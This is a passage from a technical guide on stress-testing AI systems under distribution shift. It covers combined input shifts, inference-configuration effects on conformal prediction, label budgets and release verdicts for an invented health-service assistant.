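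The effect of prompt wording varies greatly between models. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, gave vision-language models three prompts that asked for the same classification of simple shapes. LLaVA-1.5 scored 49%, 73% and 86%, while GPT-4o scored 93% with all three. Both models are old, but the contrast is a reason to test wording on the model being evaluated. The paper's main comparison uses each model's best prompt. A stress test should instead use the product's own prompt and report the range of scores across the other prompts.

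### Combining shifts without testing every combination

Real inputs often shift in several ways at once, as when someone sends a blurred photograph with a mistyped question. Jeon and colleagues created single and combined shifts in 168 pairs of source and target datasets. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but the hardest shift in a combination tended to account for most of the difficulty. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, adding other shifts lowered accuracy very little. Testing each shift alone is therefore a good start, but it misses some failures.

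Wan and Wang used 1,500 questions about photographs to look for failures that appear only when image and text changes are combined. They altered the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This made 40 single changes and 400 combinations of an image change with a text change. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, passed the original version and all 40 single changes on 540 and 658 questions, respectively. They failed at least one combination on 29% and 26% of those questions.

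Those percentages count a question as failed if any of its 400 combinations fails. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed. Because a user sends only one version of a question, this lower figure is closer to the failure rate in use, though the combinations users send may be more or less harmful than average. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again.

Testing only the strongest changes also missed failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed at least one other test. Each strength used a separate random alteration, so a heavily mistyped question did not necessarily contain the typo that caused a failure in a lightly mistyped version.

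Software testers often use pairwise testing, which covers every pair of levels from any two axes. Four levels of typing errors, three lengths, three wordings and three languages make 108 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones include every pair. The method does not cover every combination of three or more levels, as *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes.

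Wan and Wang compared several ways to choose 25 combinations for each question. Pairwise designs found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models, and starting with the strongest changes found 65% and 68%. Ordering the combinations based on other models' failures found 80% for both. This last method requires full results from earlier models, so it suits teams that test successive versions.

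*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts accuracy on the untested combinations. They run all tests with one or two changes, then train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate accuracy under three or four. With three changes at six levels each (including none), this means running 91 tests and predicting 125. They report an overall error below 7% with 60 to 80% fewer model runs. When all three changes were severe, however, the error reached 10.9 points on one task. The method predicts average accuracy and cannot identify which requests will fail.

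Most teams can reasonably test each level of each axis alone and every pair of axes at moderate and high levels. They can then add a random sample of real inputs that combine several shifts, to see how often the combinations occur.

### Changes in the system itself

The model's behaviour can also shift when the questions stay the same but the inference configuration changes. This configuration is the set of choices made when running a trained model, such as its temperature and its quantization (storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory). In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effects of calibrating under one configuration and deploying under another.

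Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the tester records the probability the model assigned to the right answer on each calibration question, then sets a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose probability meets or exceeds the cutoff. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions and the configuration is the same, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average.

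Changing the temperature breaks this guarantee. If two answers have raw scores of 2 and 0, the second has a probability of 27% at a temperature of 2 but only 2% at 0.5. A cutoff of 20% would keep that answer in the set at a temperature of 2 and drop it at 0.5, even when it is right.

The audit covered eight small models, four benchmarks and 12 configurations (three levels of precision and four temperatures). In one comparison, deployment always used 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, answer sets calibrated under the same configuration contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When calibration used one of the other 11 configurations, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst. On CommonsenseQA, the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%.

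Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or precision is enough to cause the problem. But these averages combine the two settings, and nine of the 11 mismatched configurations had a different temperature, so precision alone may matter much less. The effect also varied between models, and some sets became larger than necessary. Calibrating under every configuration and keeping the most cautious cutoff restored coverage in nearly every case but made the sets larger.

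Ordinary confidence scores depend on the same settings, so a team that might move its product to a cheaper server should score the test with both configurations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with different precision or context lengths. It advises comparing a small trial run with published scores and investigating large discrepancies.

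### Quotas and the label budget

To estimate overall accuracy as precisely as possible, a tester should give group g a number of labels proportional to

β_g × √( acc_g × (1 − acc_g) ),

where β_g is the group's share of deployment. This rule, Neyman allocation, gives more labels to groups that are large or have accuracy near 50%. For the assistant, 300 fresh labels could go to the three groups in these ways:

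| Allocation | A / B / C | Standard error, overall | 95% margin, group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deployment | 120 / 90 / 90 | 2.2 points | 10.1 points |
| Equal | 100 / 100 / 100 | 2.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Neyman | 74 / 102 / 124 | 2.0 points | 8.6 points |

How labels are allocated across groups hardly affects the overall figure here. Equal allocation works well because the groups are about the same size in deployment, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that it can waste labels on small groups when most outputs fall in one or two large ones.

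None of these allocations gives group C enough labels for its own rule. Group C has 50 labels and needs about 320 more to reach the 369 that would narrow its interval to about 5 points either way. *TS-Neyman* (2026) presents a method for adjusting the allocation as labels arrive, and recommends combining such methods with a minimum quota for each group.

The audit needs a random sample of deployment questions, and labels from that sample can also count towards the quota. About 60 of 200 random questions will come from group C. The service can then pick 260 more from that group and label 460 questions in all, instead of 520.

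If the audit supports the old labels and accuracy in each group stays the same, the old and new labels together give a standard error of 1.2 points for overall accuracy. If the audit fails, the service has to discard the old labels, but the 460 new ones alone would give a standard error of 2.0 points, slightly lower than the 2.3 points from reweighting the original 1,000.

### The verdict on the invented assistant

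Before the service buys any new labels, the results are:

| Rule | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the deployment mix at least 75% | 80% | 75.5 to 84.5% | Pass |
| IW-ECE at most 5% | 8.25% | Not used | Fail |
| Group A at least 60% | 95% | 93 to 96% | Pass |
| Group B at least 60% | 80% | 73 to 86% | Pass |
| Group C at least 60% | 60% | 46 to 72% | Undecided |

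The service should not release the assistant as planned. Even the pass on overall accuracy is fragile. If one more question in every hundred came from group C instead of group A, the lower end of the interval would fall just below 75%.

The calibration verdict depends partly on how the service wrote its rule. The bootstrap interval for IW-ECE is roughly 4% to 13%, so a rule based on the interval would have left this result undecided, though the assistant would not have passed under either rule.

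With 320 more labels, group C would pass if at least 241 of its 370 answers (65%) were right, which would require at least 211 right answers among the new 320. If the group's true accuracy is 70%, it has a 95% chance of passing. If its true accuracy is exactly 60%, the group will almost certainly remain undecided, and the service would do better to spend the money on improving the assistant for these writers.

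### What recalibration could mend

Lowering the assistant's two confidence levels to their weighted accuracies, 86.6% and 62.2%, would give patients a more accurate confidence figure. But the resulting IW-ECE of zero would apply only to the labels used to choose these levels, so the service would have to measure IW-ECE again on other labels. A random sample of 200 is barely enough for this. On a sample of that size, even a perfectly calibrated assistant would show a calibration error of about 3% on average, and more than 5% about one time in eight.

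Recalibration would not correct any answers, so those in the higher bin would still be wrong 13% of the time. If the service had planned to show patients only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right, none would now qualify, and nurses would have to handle every question.

A single adjustment for all users would also make calibration worse for some of them. Calibration error would fall from 25% to 17% in group C but rise from 3% to 11% in group A, because the assistant would become underconfident on routine questions. Setting confidence levels separately for each group would avoid this, but the service would need to recognise which group each question belongs to and have enough labels in each group.

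Another option is to release the assistant for groups A and B only. On that mix, its accuracy would be 89% (86 to 91%) and its IW-ECE 1.9%, so it would pass every rule. Nurses would have to answer the other 30% of questions, and second-language writers would lose access to a service that others have. Because this option came up only after the results, the service should confirm it on new labels.

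### Whether the evidence settles the decision

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) proposes a general test of whether a benchmark can support a decision. Let E(s) be the evidence the benchmark records about a case s, and D(s) the right action for that case. The evidence settles the decision only if all cases with the same E(s) have the same D(s).

The assistant's validation accuracy of 91% is not enough to decide whether to release it. In a service where the mix of questions matches validation, accuracy in use is also 91% and release is right. In another service, where half the questions come from group C, accuracy is 73% and release is wrong. Because both services have the same validation score, no recalculation of that score alone can distinguish them, but recording the mix of questions in each service can.

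The paper demonstrates the problem in a simulated space. Each case was a point in eight dimensions, and the benchmark measured only three. The quantity that mattered in deployment depended partly on the others. Conformal intervals designed to cover 95% of true values covered 94.98% for the quantity that the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% for the deployment quantity. Coverage rose to 94.91% when Mansouri and Arai widened each interval to

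estimate ± (δ + R × g).

Here δ bounds the error on the benchmark, g is the size of the part of the deployment quantity that the benchmark misses, and R is how far cases can differ in that direction. At the largest g, the intervals were narrow enough to settle only 45.4% of decisions, even with no benchmark error (δ = 0).

Mansouri and Arai chose the geometry of this space, so 10% is not an estimate of how badly real benchmarks transfer. Nobody knows R or g for a language model, but a reviewer can still apply the basic test by looking for two plausible deployments that have the same results but call for different decisions. If such a pair exists, the team should measure whatever distinguishes the two deployments.

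They also tested a policy on materials data. It decided immediately only when all similar past cases agreed, and measured the property directly in the rest. Wrong decisions fell from 20.3% to 0.128%, mainly because the policy measured nearly everything and decided only 2.5% of cases immediately. A further measurement is worth its cost if

cost of a measurement < cost of a wrong decision × (wrong decisions avoided / measurements made).

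For the materials, the break-even point was 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. The health service can apply the same formula to nurses' checks, assuming the nurses catch every error. In deployment, 38% of the answers with 70% confidence are wrong, so checking them is worthwhile if a check costs less than 38% of the harm from a wrong answer. For answers with 95% confidence, the limit is 13%.

### Reruns and tuning on the test

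The service should repeat the test if any of these things happens:

- The model, prompt, inference configuration or document collection changes.
- The right answers change, for instance because of new medical guidance.
- The mix of questions moves outside the range for which the rules still pass.
- The share of high-confidence answers in the logs differs clearly from the forecast of 73%.
- A period fixed in advance, such as three months, has passed.

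With the original labels, shifting one percentage point of the mix from group A to group C would trigger a rerun. With the 460 extra labels and unchanged accuracies, the model would still pass on overall accuracy after a seven-point shift.

Each rerun gives a bad model another chance to pass. A model exactly at the accuracy threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but a 26% chance of passing at least one of 12 tests on fresh samples. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, requires every audit to use part of an error budget fixed in advance, even if the team abandons the audit. If the health service had planned two looks at group C, it could have used a 97.5% interval for each. The model would then have needed 244 right answers out of 370 for that group instead of 241.

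Reusing the same questions is worse, because developers can tune the system to them. Suppose the service tries 20 equally good prompts and picks the one with the highest weighted accuracy. With a standard error of 2.3 points and independent errors, the chosen prompt would look about 4.3 points better than it is. The real bias would be smaller because the system would get many of the same questions wrong with different prompts.

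The International Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the final evaluation, but says absolute numbers matter more than percentages. A quarter of the assistant's validation set would contain only 12 or 13 questions from group C, so the service should set its quotas for the final set first and tune on what remains. NIST goes further and keeps the test data hidden from developers in a programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

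### A reporting template

Published results often lack the details needed to repeat them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one basic setting, such as the temperature. A stress-test report should also let the reader trace each verdict back to its assumptions:

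| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| Decision | The action, the thresholds, who set them and when |
| Target | Users, period, sampling unit, expected and harsher mixes |
| System | Model version, prompt, precision, temperature, provider, tools and date of the documents |
| Labels | Number by group and source, marking rules, and which labels the developers used for tuning |
| Weights | Features, any ceiling, average before normalising, effective sample size, and share of the target with no similar source inputs |
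| Calibration | Confidence signal, bins, IW-ECE, its interval and the result expected from a calibrated model |
| Groups | Size, accuracy and interval for every group, including undecided ones |
| Stress axes | Levels, combinations tested and combinations left out |
| Audit | Number of fresh labels, difference from the weighted estimate, its interval and the tolerance |
| Verdicts | Pass, fail or undecided for each rule, and the cost of settling the undecided ones |
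| Rerun | Events and dates that require a new test |

### Common errors and their symptoms

| Error | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the stress test | Scores rise with each version, but accuracy on new labels does not | Keep a final set that developers never see |
| Choosing thresholds after the results | The threshold is just below the score, and no dated record of it exists | Preregister the rules |
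| Weighting on features that miss the shift | Effective sample size is close to the full sample, though the inputs look different to a reader | Add the missing variable or use a better representation |
| Ignoring new kinds of input | The raw weights average well below 1 | Label some of the new inputs |
| Weighting each answer's absolute gap | "Calibration error" is high even for simulated, perfectly calibrated answers | Sum the signed gaps in each bin first |
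| Testing under the wrong configuration | Confidence in the logs differs from confidence on the same prompts in the test | Score again with the product's settings |
| Using an old answer key | Errors cluster on questions whose answers have changed | Mark the stored answers again |
| Mixing dates in a random split | The test score is higher than accuracy in the latest month | Test on later periods only |
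| Treating a small group as passed | The group's interval extends below the threshold | Call it undecided and set a quota |
| Testing only the strongest changes | Inputs that passed fail under milder combinations | Include some intermediate levels |
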